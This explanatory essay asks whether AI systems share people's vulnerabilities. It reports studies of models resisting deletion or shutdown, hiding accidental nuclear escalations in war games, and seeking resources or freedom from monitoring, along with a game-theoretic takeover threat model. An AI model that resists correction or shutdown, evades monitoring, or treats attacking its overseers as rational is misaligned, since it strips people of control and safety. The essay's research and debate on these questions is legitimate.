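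A model's weights are easy to protect. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If three distant sites each hold a copy, and each has a 1 percent chance of burning down in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. Carelessness can still destroy data. In 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre wiped out 858 terabytes of officials' files that nobody had backed up. But a company's weights are most likely to disappear because the company chooses to delete them. Running copies of a model, however, end all the time, usually because somebody has finished a task.

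Hao and Ho tested whether it matters which of these a model takes itself to be. They trained five openly available models on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs for each kind of self. The answers described only what the model was and when it would end, not any wish to survive. The researchers then proposed various changes to each model. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, and models trained to identify with a running copy rejected its termination 52 points more often. The models mostly did not become more protective of anything else.

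In multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, models that identified with their weights agreed to their own shutdown and deletion 74 percent of the time when an identical system would carry on the work elsewhere, but only 18 percent of the time when the replacement was an unrelated model. These answers may not predict what a system would do with real control over its servers, but they suggest that whoever trains an AI system partly determines what it treats as a loss. An AI delegate that identified with its weights would have little reason to fear a flood in the town it governs if copies existed elsewhere, even if the flood destroyed the computers it was running on. The same flood could injure or kill a human mayor, who is usually in the town.

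### Comparing the harms

| Harm | Direct effect on people | Direct effect on the computers | If it goes on for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Illness and death | None | Too few technicians and power workers |
| Famine | Starvation | None | Same, if it reaches those workers |
| Polluted air | Heart and lung disease | Little, apart from corrosion | Little |
| Warming | Heat deaths, floods, lost crops | Costlier cooling, some shutdowns | Owners can build somewhere cooler |
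| Financial collapse | Lost jobs and savings | None | Owners may switch models off and cancel successors |
| Nuclear war | Blast, burns, radiation | Blast, and pulses that damage electronics | No power or spare parts |
| Solar storm | Almost none on the ground | Power cuts | Damaged transformers take long to replace |
| Grid failure | No heating, pumped water or lifts | Shutdown once backup power runs out | Running copies end, stored weights survive |

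A disaster for people can leave computers unharmed. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people by official counts, while demand for data centres rose because so many others were working and shopping from home.

An AI system that wanted to keep running would have more reason than most people to worry about solar storms, which can cut off its electricity. The storm that hit Quebec in March 1989 injured nobody directly, but it disrupted the power grid and left six million people without electricity for about nine hours.

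Even when a disaster stops both people and AI systems, the losses are unequal because people who die cannot be brought back. When much of the Texas grid failed in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths. A server that loses power can restart from the same weights when the power returns, though it may lose its latest work. In July 2022, a deadly heatwave took London past 40°C, and cooling failures shut down parts of Google's and Oracle's data centres there. Both companies had them running again within about a day.

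An AI delegate running a town's waterworks might depend on the town's water, since many data centres use water for cooling. A drought could then harm both the delegate and the town. But lead in the water would poison the town's children without damaging the chips, so the delegate would share the risk of a shortage but avoid much of the risk from poor water quality.

### What computers need from people

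Over a longer period, the computers depend on people for nearly everything. Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. People run the power stations, repair the lines and deliver fuel for the backup generators, which typically have only enough fuel on site to run for a day or a few days.

The chips also break. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that unexpected faults interrupted one training run 419 times in 54 days. The run used 16,384 chips, and faults in the chips or their memory caused nearly half the interruptions. Software handled all but three interruptions without much human help, but people still have to replace dead parts. If every chip and memory fault had ruined a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, and half would still work after seven years without repairs. So without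 workers, most AI systems would stop for lack of power long before they stopped for lack of chips.

Replacing the chips is much harder than keeping them running. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, uses them to make most of the leading AI chips. Chipmakers also need silicon melted in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, and most of that quartz comes from around one small town in North Carolina. A hurricane stopped the mines there for a while in 2024. AI systems therefore depend on miners, lorry drivers and the people who feed them.

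Any AI system that wants to continue needs a working economy, as Olson's ruler does, so it has a reason to avoid a collapse of civilisation. It has a much weaker reason to look after each person, because plenty of people are outside the part of the economy it needs. For example, the famine that began in Sudan in 2024 didn't slow the building of data centres in Virginia.

The dependence is also weaker for a system that only needs to survive on a small scale. A server with eight chips can run some large models on about 10 kilowatts, roughly what eight American homes use. With solar panels, batteries and spare parts, a few such servers might keep running for years after the grid failed, as long as there was some way to install the parts.

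### When the dependence could end

However clever their software, AI systems would still depend on people until robots could maintain the data centres and power stations, mine the materials, make the chips, and build more robots without human help. If only people could do even one essential step, AI systems would need those people, though perhaps only a few thousand of them.

Researchers disagree widely about when this might happen. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that once AI could do all thinking work, robot factories using existing physical technology could double in number about once a year. At that pace a thousandfold increase would take ten years, though they expect better technology to speed it up. Their estimate starts from a point AI has not yet reached, so it doesn't give a date.

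*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario with earlier dates. In one of its two endings, robots have taken over enough of the economy by 2030 that the AI systems no longer need people and kill almost everyone with engineered diseases. This fits the table of harms because disease doesn't damage machines.

Others expect a much longer wait. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations adopt new technology slowly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in January 2026 that robot hands in practical use would still be far worse than human hands after 2036. If he is right, AI systems will still need people to change the cables. But a system can also plan ten years ahead, so even a distant end to this dependence could weaken its reason to cooperate now.

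### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Nuclear war would destroy people and data centres alike, and researchers have watched AI models make decisions about it, though only in games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three models in charge of two imaginary nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other six times per pair and themselves once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. (Stanford researchers had already found in 2024 that older models tended to escalate.)

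In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. There were 30 possible actions:

- Eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender.
- A return of all forces to their positions before the crisis.
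- Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, ending in all-out conventional war.
- Five steps from saying that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to one nuclear strike on a military target.
- Four more severe steps, two of them further strikes and two of them threats against cities or of a final, full-scale attack.
- Strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

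The models saw descriptions of these actions but not their scores, which ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for strategic war. Whichever side chose the higher action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Choosing a nuclear action also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, in which the game raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident was informed of it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental.

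| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| A tactical (battlefield) strike or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| A threat to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Press reports differ on what happened in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of the 21, because Payne's paper uses that figure for two findings. The first is that both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and the second is that at least one side reached the level of a tactical strike. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the first in its headline, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports the second. The game without a tactical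 strike was evidently the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

The figure for tactical strikes may be slightly too high because it covers every action at or above that level, including the two that were only threats. Payne's counts also include accidents. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident turned into all-out war.

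Threats to destroy cities, or something worse, occurred in 76 percent of the games. After a nuclear action of any kind, including signals, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Payne writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, that losing models "escalated or died trying". The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

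### Do the models escalate because they have nothing to lose?

One of Payne's explanations is that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A reader could easily go on to blame the models' lack of any stake in the outcome, since no missile could hit them and losing a game did not harm them.

But that was equally true in every game, and their behaviour still varied greatly. In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in 17 percent of its appearances. In the twelve games with a deadline, it did so every time. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75 percent of those with one. Members of Congress changed their votes on conscription when the danger to their own sons changed, but GPT-5.2's behaviour changed without any change in its own situation. The deadline games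 also used different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Changing the language can have a similar effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a rival without risk of retaliation. When the country was winning anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test, the prompt stayed in English but told Claude which language to reason in. Claude recommended a launch 93 percent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 percent in Japanese.

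Touchent's prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Claude brought them up anyway in 13 of its 30 English answers, and launched in only 1 of those 13, compared with 11 of the other 17. Mentioning them may not have caused the restraint, since Claude produced both together. Still, the restraint looks more like care than exposure, because neither the attacking country nor Claude was in danger. Five of the other models launched in most runs, whatever the language.

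GPT-5.2 was one of those five, and it launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of Touchent's test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, asked GPT-5.2 and seven other models for advice on 76 nuclear crises written by experts. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use them most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. So a model with nothing at stake may launch almost always, sometimes or almost never, depending on how researchers set up the question.

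The rules of Payne's game may explain why its players escalated. They rewarded the side that escalated further and gave no credit for lives saved, so a concession could only lose ground. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear powers in which the AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players twice found a way out of the crisis, but they used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the goals or the freely written moves explain the difference from Payne's results.

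Payne's prompts also strongly encouraged escalation. One told both sides that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Another said that defeat would mean the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders, and that "all options must be considered". The leaders in the story therefore had much to lose, and the models often escalated to avoid losing it. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of their eight models. Seven of the eight also made nuclear choices most often when advising North Korea.

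That last result suggests that models partly repeat what they have read. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the available writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private meetings that no model has read about. League and Dawson saw a simpler case of repetition in some Napoleonic war games, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

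Training text can't explain everything either, since the same model behaved differently when the deadline or language changed. More likely, training supplies several ways of reasoning about nuclear war, and the prompt and rules affect which one a model uses.

Human players don't risk their lives in a war game either. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Its players were safe, though a real war would have endangered them. League and Dawson say games give human players a strong bias towards action. Payne didn't run his 21 games with people, so nobody knows whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models did.

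Having nothing to lose could still make models somewhat more aggressive in all these settings. A fair test would have people and models play the same game, and would include some models trained to treat a nuclear exchange as their own destruction. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" and that he is concerned about models that advise the people who hold those keys. A real war would endanger those people, so they have a reason to question a model that recommends one, if they have time.

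## Making AI systems vulnerable so that they care

The models in the nuclear war games had nothing of their own at stake, and some researchers see this as a fault that engineers could correct. These researchers want to give an AI system something like a body that it must keep in working order. They hope that a system with its own well-being to protect will also come to protect the well-being of people.

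### A body for the machine

The idea comes from homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps conditions such as its temperature and blood sugar within the range it needs to survive. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio noted that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and asked whose goals those are. They thought an intelligent machine should have a "meta-goal of self-preservation", which might lead it to care about what it does. They hoped to build such machines with soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, some of which can detect damage or repair themselves.

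A machine that wants to survive might come to treat people as a threat. According to ScienceAlert, Man and Damasio answered that robots that get better at feeling will also get better at empathy. That doesn't follow automatically, since a person in severe pain feels a great deal but may have no attention left for anyone else.

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, made empathy central to the proposal. They objected that existing work on artificial empathy taught machines to recognise feelings and act sympathetically without making those feelings matter to the machines. They concluded that AI must be vulnerable as well as empathic to avoid behaving like a sociopath.

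Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes how programmers might make an AI vulnerable. They would give it internal variables that represent its health. Bad actions would upset these variables and good actions would steady them. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea.

But somebody has to decide which actions count as bad. If the "health" of an AI delegate at the waterworks falls whenever it lets lead into the supply, a programmer must have connected the two. Nobody has to arrange for lead to harm a commissioner who drinks the water. The programmer's connection is a penalty, and it will cover only the harms that the programmer thought of.

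### Could care arise by itself?

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that care could develop without anyone programming it in. They borrow two phrases from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the program that chooses its actions. "Being-towards-death" means that unless the agent keeps making an effort, it drifts towards a state from which it can never act again, whereas in most training simulations an agent that dies starts over.

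A mortal agent benefits from keeping its options open, and over a long period those options depend on others. A partner might share information or repair a broken arm, so the agent has reason to keep the partner in good condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues also think an agent that never fully controls its own body might come to treat a reliable, predictable partner as an extension of itself.

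Olson's bandit protected his taxpayers for a similar reason and had no reason to protect people who would never pay tax. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention care for the elderly as a use for their machines. But a woman with advanced dementia is unpredictable and can't repair a robot's arm, so neither argument gives a robot much reason to look after her.

They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move around more. The designers hadn't told it to help the pet, but they had included the pet's states among those the agent took into account. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, also starts from Heidegger but concludes that because AI systems lack care, they should be treated as equipment, not as defective imitations of people.

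### Two agents and one supply of food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used a simulation to test whether vulnerable agents help each other. They based it on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food with a neighbour on the other side of a mesh.

In the simplest version, an agent's energy is either high or low (hungry). One agent, the "possessor", has food, and at each step it either eats or passes the food to its "partner", which can only wait. At each step, an agent that gets no food has a one in ten chance of becoming hungry, and it then stays hungry until it eats. The run ends if either agent is hungry for ten steps in a row.

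The possessor learns by trial and error to reduce a number called its drive, *D*, which measures how far it is from the state it should maintain. Its own drive is about 0.05 when it is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. In some versions, Yoshida and Man also coupled it to its partner:

*D* = *D_self* + *w* × *D_partner*, with *w* = 0.5.

The partner's hunger then counts half as much as the possessor's own.

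| Possessor | Partner | Drive without coupling | Drive with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Fed | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Fed | Hungry | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Hungry | Fed | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Hungry | Hungry | 3.00 | 4.49 |

Suppose the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, it stays fed, but if it passes the food, it has a one in ten chance of becoming hungry. An uncoupled agent gains nothing by taking that chance. For a coupled agent, feeding the partner lowers the drive by 1.47, while the risk of hunger raises it by 0.29 on average, so the agent passes the food. An agent that looked just one step ahead would pass the food for any *w* above 0.1.

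Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor, training each kind 20 times.

| Condition | Sees partner's energy? | Coupled? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, without knowing when the partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more readily when the partner was hungry |

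Uncoupled agents let their partners starve, even though a partner's death ended the run for both, because ending the run didn't lower their score. The training rewarded a fall in drive and penalised a rise. An agent that always eats keeps its drive at 0.05, so it scores zero at every step, and it also scores zero after the run ends. It therefore wasn't mortal in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues mean.

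### Reading the partner's face

Yoshida and Man then put the partner at one end of a row of five squares and the food at the other, so the possessor had to carry each meal across. Energy now varied continuously around a set point of 0. Each step used 0.003 and a meal added 0.1. The run ended if either agent's energy went above 1 or below −1.

In one set of tests, the possessor no longer saw its partner's true energy, only an "expression" of five numbers that a fixed formula computed from that energy. The same formula produced the possessor's own expressions, so the possessor could train a decoder to match its own expressions to its energy levels, then use the decoder to infer its partner's energy.

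| Possessor | Average run, trained decoder | Average run, untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed partner only | 342–356 steps | 295–368 steps |
| Coupled only | 2,147 steps | 1,628 steps |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 steps | 1,125–1,182 steps |

(The ranges cover two versions, one in which the possessor observed the raw expression and one in which it observed the decoded energy.)

A partner that starts at the set point and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so the observers did little better than if they had never delivered a meal. But helping would have taken little effort, since the partner needed one meal about every 33 steps, a delivery and the walk back took about ten steps, and walking used no more energy than standing still.

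The margins of error are several hundred steps wide, so the advantage of coupling with observation over coupling alone may be due to chance. The gap between coupled agents and agents that only observed is much too large to be due to chance. Yoshida and Man were surprised that coupled agents survived fairly long even with an untrained decoder, and they can't fully explain why.

In another version, both agents moved freely around a field, and an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other brought it food. Each agent might therefore need rescuing, but again only coupled agents learned to help. This is some evidence against the hope that shared danger leads to care. However, the training discounted rewards by 1 percent per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and a reward that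 far away counted for almost nothing. The argument by Christov-Moore and colleagues is about agents that plan far ahead, and these agents did not.

### The term that did the work

Agents didn't help in any of these settings when they had only their own energy level to protect. They helped once Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to the formula and chose its weight. In an earlier version of the paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man similarly concluded that helping seems to need some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

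The added term is closer to care than to exposure, because a hungry partner takes no energy from the possessor and its hunger matters only because the formula includes it. The official described earlier, who weighed each stranger's loss at 1/20,000 of a personal loss, was using the same formula with a much smaller *w*.

It is therefore unclear why the agent needs a body. None of the four conditions included an agent with its partner's drive but none of its own. In the simplest game, such an agent would presumably pass the food at every step until it starved. But an AI delegate powered by the grid doesn't have to choose between eating and sharing, so a designer could leave out *D_self*.

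One possible answer is that an agent needs a body to understand others. Yoshida and Man's possessor learned to read its partner's state from its own, but only because both used the same formula for their expressions. A robot whose "hunger" is a low battery can't learn from its own battery what a frightened patient looks like. It would have to learn that from people, as language models already do from text.

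These agents are also far simpler than large language models. In the food-passing game, the possessor's network had a hidden layer of 16 units, while a large language model has billions of weights. A language model also can't starve because of anything it writes. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that battery depletion, sensor damage or overload could take the place of hunger in a machine, but only if they help control what it does. Under that condition, a prompt that merely tells a chatbot its battery is low would not count.

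Prompting also seems a weak way to produce empathy. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, found it easy to make chatbots act like sociopaths, but prompting them to be very kind left them "kind of neutral", according to Crable. Companies had probably already trained those chatbots to be considerate, which may have left little room for improvement.

### A reason to resist shutdown

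A system that wants to keep itself going has a reason to stop people from switching it off. With *w* at 0.5, a coupled agent will avoid one unit of harm to itself even if doing so causes its partner almost two units. If shutdown counts as a large harm, the agent will resist it unless staying on would hurt people a great deal.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks that a machine would need a fragile, self-maintaining body to care about its survival. He adds that such a machine would put its survival ahead of its owner's goals. For example, if its owner wanted to send it to Mars, it might object that the trip was too risky.

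Leaving out *D_self* might not be enough to prevent resistance. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees, arguing that a person fetching someone a coffee doesn't first try to make sure nobody can stop them.

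Some AI agents have already resisted deactivation in tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this to the pursuit of goals, not to a survival instinct. In one test, researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs. An artificial survival instinct would give a system another reason to resist that would remain after it had finished its task. Hao and Ho's experiments on models' sense of self suggest that this danger is real.

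Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might resist shutdown, but argue that a powerful AI with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. But people are most likely to want to shut a system down when they think its priorities have gone wrong.

Removing an AI's concern for itself has risks too. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on different sets of principles. One set described a virtuous agent with its own projects and sense of dignity, and another described a subordinate agent that takes its goals from humans. As training increased, the "virtuous" models showed more of the attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as seeking resources or freedom from monitoring. The subordinate models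 showed the least, but people could more easily get them to help with harmful tasks such as cybercrime and misinformation. An AI that had money or property to lose, rather than a body, would also have an interest of its own to defend.

### Calming people instead of helping them

An agent that relies on a decoder reduces the distress it detects, which may not be the distress that exists. In Yoshida and Man's experiment, the partner's expression always depended on its energy, and the possessor could not change one without the other. An AI delegate running a nursing home could make residents look calmer without relieving their pain. If its drive fell when their faces looked calmer, it could treat their pain, but it could also give them all sedatives, and it would not help a resident who hid her pain.

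The formula does prevent the agent from increasing its total reward by starving its partner and then feeding it. The agent loses as much reward when its partner grows hungrier as it gains by feeding the partner later.

But a partner's drive is never below zero, so a partner can only add to the agent's distress. If a resident dies and drops out of the calculation, the delegate's drive falls. A designer could fix this by counting a death as permanent, extreme distress. That might work, but the resident's life would again matter because of the designer's choice rather than the machine's vulnerability.

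### If the machine can suffer

A machine that really felt hunger would also have a claim to decent treatment. When Man and Damasio published their proposal, SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) raised the moral problem of creating servants that want to survive. Coupling would make this problem worse. If drive measured suffering, a machine with *w* at 0.5 would suffer half as much as the person it looked after, in addition to any suffering of its own, and a company might run millions of such machines.

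If the machine feels nothing, that moral problem disappears, but so does part of the argument for vulnerability. A network with 16 hidden units still fed its partner, though it presumably felt nothing.

### Hinton's AI mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" directly into AI, so that it would still care about people after becoming much smarter than they are. According to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, his reason was that a baby's control of its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build in these instincts technically.

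Fei-Fei Li, another AI pioneer, called this "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. On stage with Hinton a year later, she described AI as "a tool" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it.

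Li's objection has force because a baby has very limited control over its mother. It can cry, but it can't question her decisions or choose a different mother. A dummy will also quiet a hungry baby for a while. Mothers tend to favour their own children, as the congressmen with draft-age sons did, and a maternal AI might protect one country's citizens at the expense of everyone else.

Hinton had expected most AI mothers to keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. He made the comparison again in Tenerife in October 2026, but EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code.

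Yoshida and Man's formula shows why this is hard to predict. A coupled agent that could edit the formula could lower its drive immediately by setting *w* to zero, without feeding anyone. It would refuse if it wanted its partner fed, but not if it only wanted a low drive. Both kinds of agent might deliver the same meals until they could edit the formula.

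## Giving AI systems property and something to lose

An AI system doesn't need a body to have something to lose. If it could own money, a court could fine it, and if it could make contracts, people could stop trading with it after it broke one. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that, to protect people, capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies already can. The paper assumes that the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals people don't want, and its argument doesn't depend on whether the AI feels anything.

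### Why both sides attack

Today AI systems are property. Suppose a company finds that its system is trying to discover as many prime numbers as possible. The company will want to retrain or delete it, because the same chips could run a more useful model. A system that can plan will foresee this, so it has a reason to disable the company first, along with any government that would help the company.

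Salib and Goldstein model this as a game. Each side can either attack, meaning it tries to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Switching the AI off or retraining it counts as an attack by people. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

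If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It therefore attacks in either case, and people reason the same way. The result is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with 1,000 although each could have had 3,000 if they had ignored each other.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The order is based on the assumption that attacking a peaceful opponent yields more than peace. If an attack yielded only 2,500, because defence was easier or war more destructive, peace could hold without any new rights.

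### Why threats and protection aren't enough

Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects people to delete it. Similarly, the threat of punishment gives a robber who already faces execution no further reason to spare the witnesses.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful about punishment. It describes an AI that wants zinc and can either buy it from people or steal it. If people lose less by punishing a theft than by letting it pass, the threat of punishment is believable and the AI buys the zinc. But this AI has a lawful way to get what it wants, which an AI that can't own anything lacks.

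People could instead promise not to delete the AI, while still making it work for them nearly all the time. In one version of the game, if the AI obeys under this rule, it gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it 1,000.

This works only if there is enough to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 or it will rebel, and people need more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave it alone. In the original game a successful attacker gets 5,000, which is enough for both. If the attacker got 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, though the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The arrangement also endangers kind owners, because if people stopped exploiting the AI, it would get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by leaving them in peace.

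Even with the right numbers, the AI may not believe the promise. Every improvement in its treatment requires people to give something up, so they will be tempted to reverse it. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they can still win.

### Many small deals

A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time in return for a vaccine design.

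In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer values some goods at 6, the seller values them at 1, and they agree on a price of 3. Each ends up with 3 if both keep the bargain. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so neither will risk trading. With a court, a cheat has to pay damages and legal costs and ends up with 2, so both do better by being honest.

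Each deal earns each side 3, while a successful attack earns the attacker 5,000 but ends all trade. Deals can go on indefinitely, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

This result depends heavily on the model leaving out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. With discounting, even an endless series of deals may not be worth enough to make trade better than attacking, though Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. If each deal is worth 0.1 percent less to the parties than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. Trade would then beat attacking only if the deals were bigger, or so frequent that the discount between them was tiny.

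The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, no matter when it attacks. An AI that had already earned 6,000 from trade would have to end up with less after attacking. If it could instead keep its earnings, only future trade would restrain it. An AI that expected 1,000 more deals, worth 3,000 in total, would then attack however long it had traded peacefully, much as Olson's ruler turns to plunder when he expects to lose his territory.

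Even under the model's assumptions, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because there is no point in trading with someone who is about to destroy you. Each side will trade only if it is confident enough that the other will too, and the payoffs determine how confident it has to be.

| Deals each side expects | Value of trade to each | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
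| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, while people could still easily dominate AI systems. Choosing to trade at that point would be some evidence that people intended to keep trading.

There is evidence that giving people a financial stake can encourage peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But those voters could also die in a war, so they had other reasons to want peace.

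### Goals, power and something to sell

Property can restrain an AI only if resources help it achieve its goals. It could restrain an AI that wants to find prime numbers, which can always use another computer. It wouldn't restrain an AI that wants people dead, because the AI can't buy that from them, or one that wants only to finish its current task, because it has no use for savings.

The AI must also be unable to win a war without losing much. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each more than that.

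If the AI is stronger, the same arithmetic leaves people with a much worse settlement. Suppose the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources. The AI can then expect about 94 percent of the original total from fighting, and people can expect about 5 percent. Both sides still prefer a settlement, but people would get at most 6 percent.

Finally, people need something to sell. They could sell land and minerals for a while, but once the AI owned most of those, they would have only their work left to sell.

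### Would an AI still hire anyone?

Economists have a standard reason to think that people could find work even if AI did every job better. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Although Betty is slower, she has what economists call a comparative advantage in doing tax returns, because her time has less valuable uses.

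An AI might hire a technician for the same reason. Suppose the AI could do a repair itself, but only by using chips that could otherwise earn it $100. If the technician charges $60, hiring her saves the AI $40, even if the AI would have done a better job.

But the technician also takes up land and uses electricity. Suppose the AI could take both without a fight and earn $90 a day from them. It would lose the $40 saving but gain the $90. Comparative advantage explains why the AI does better by trading with her than by ignoring her, but it doesn't show that the AI does better by trading with her than by robbing her.

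She could be unable to support herself even if the AI never stole anything. If she rents her home and other AI systems bid up the price of the land and power she needs to $90 a day, her $60 won't cover it. Nobody would pay her more than $100, and if better chips cut the AI's own cost of a repair to $50, nobody would pay her enough to live on.

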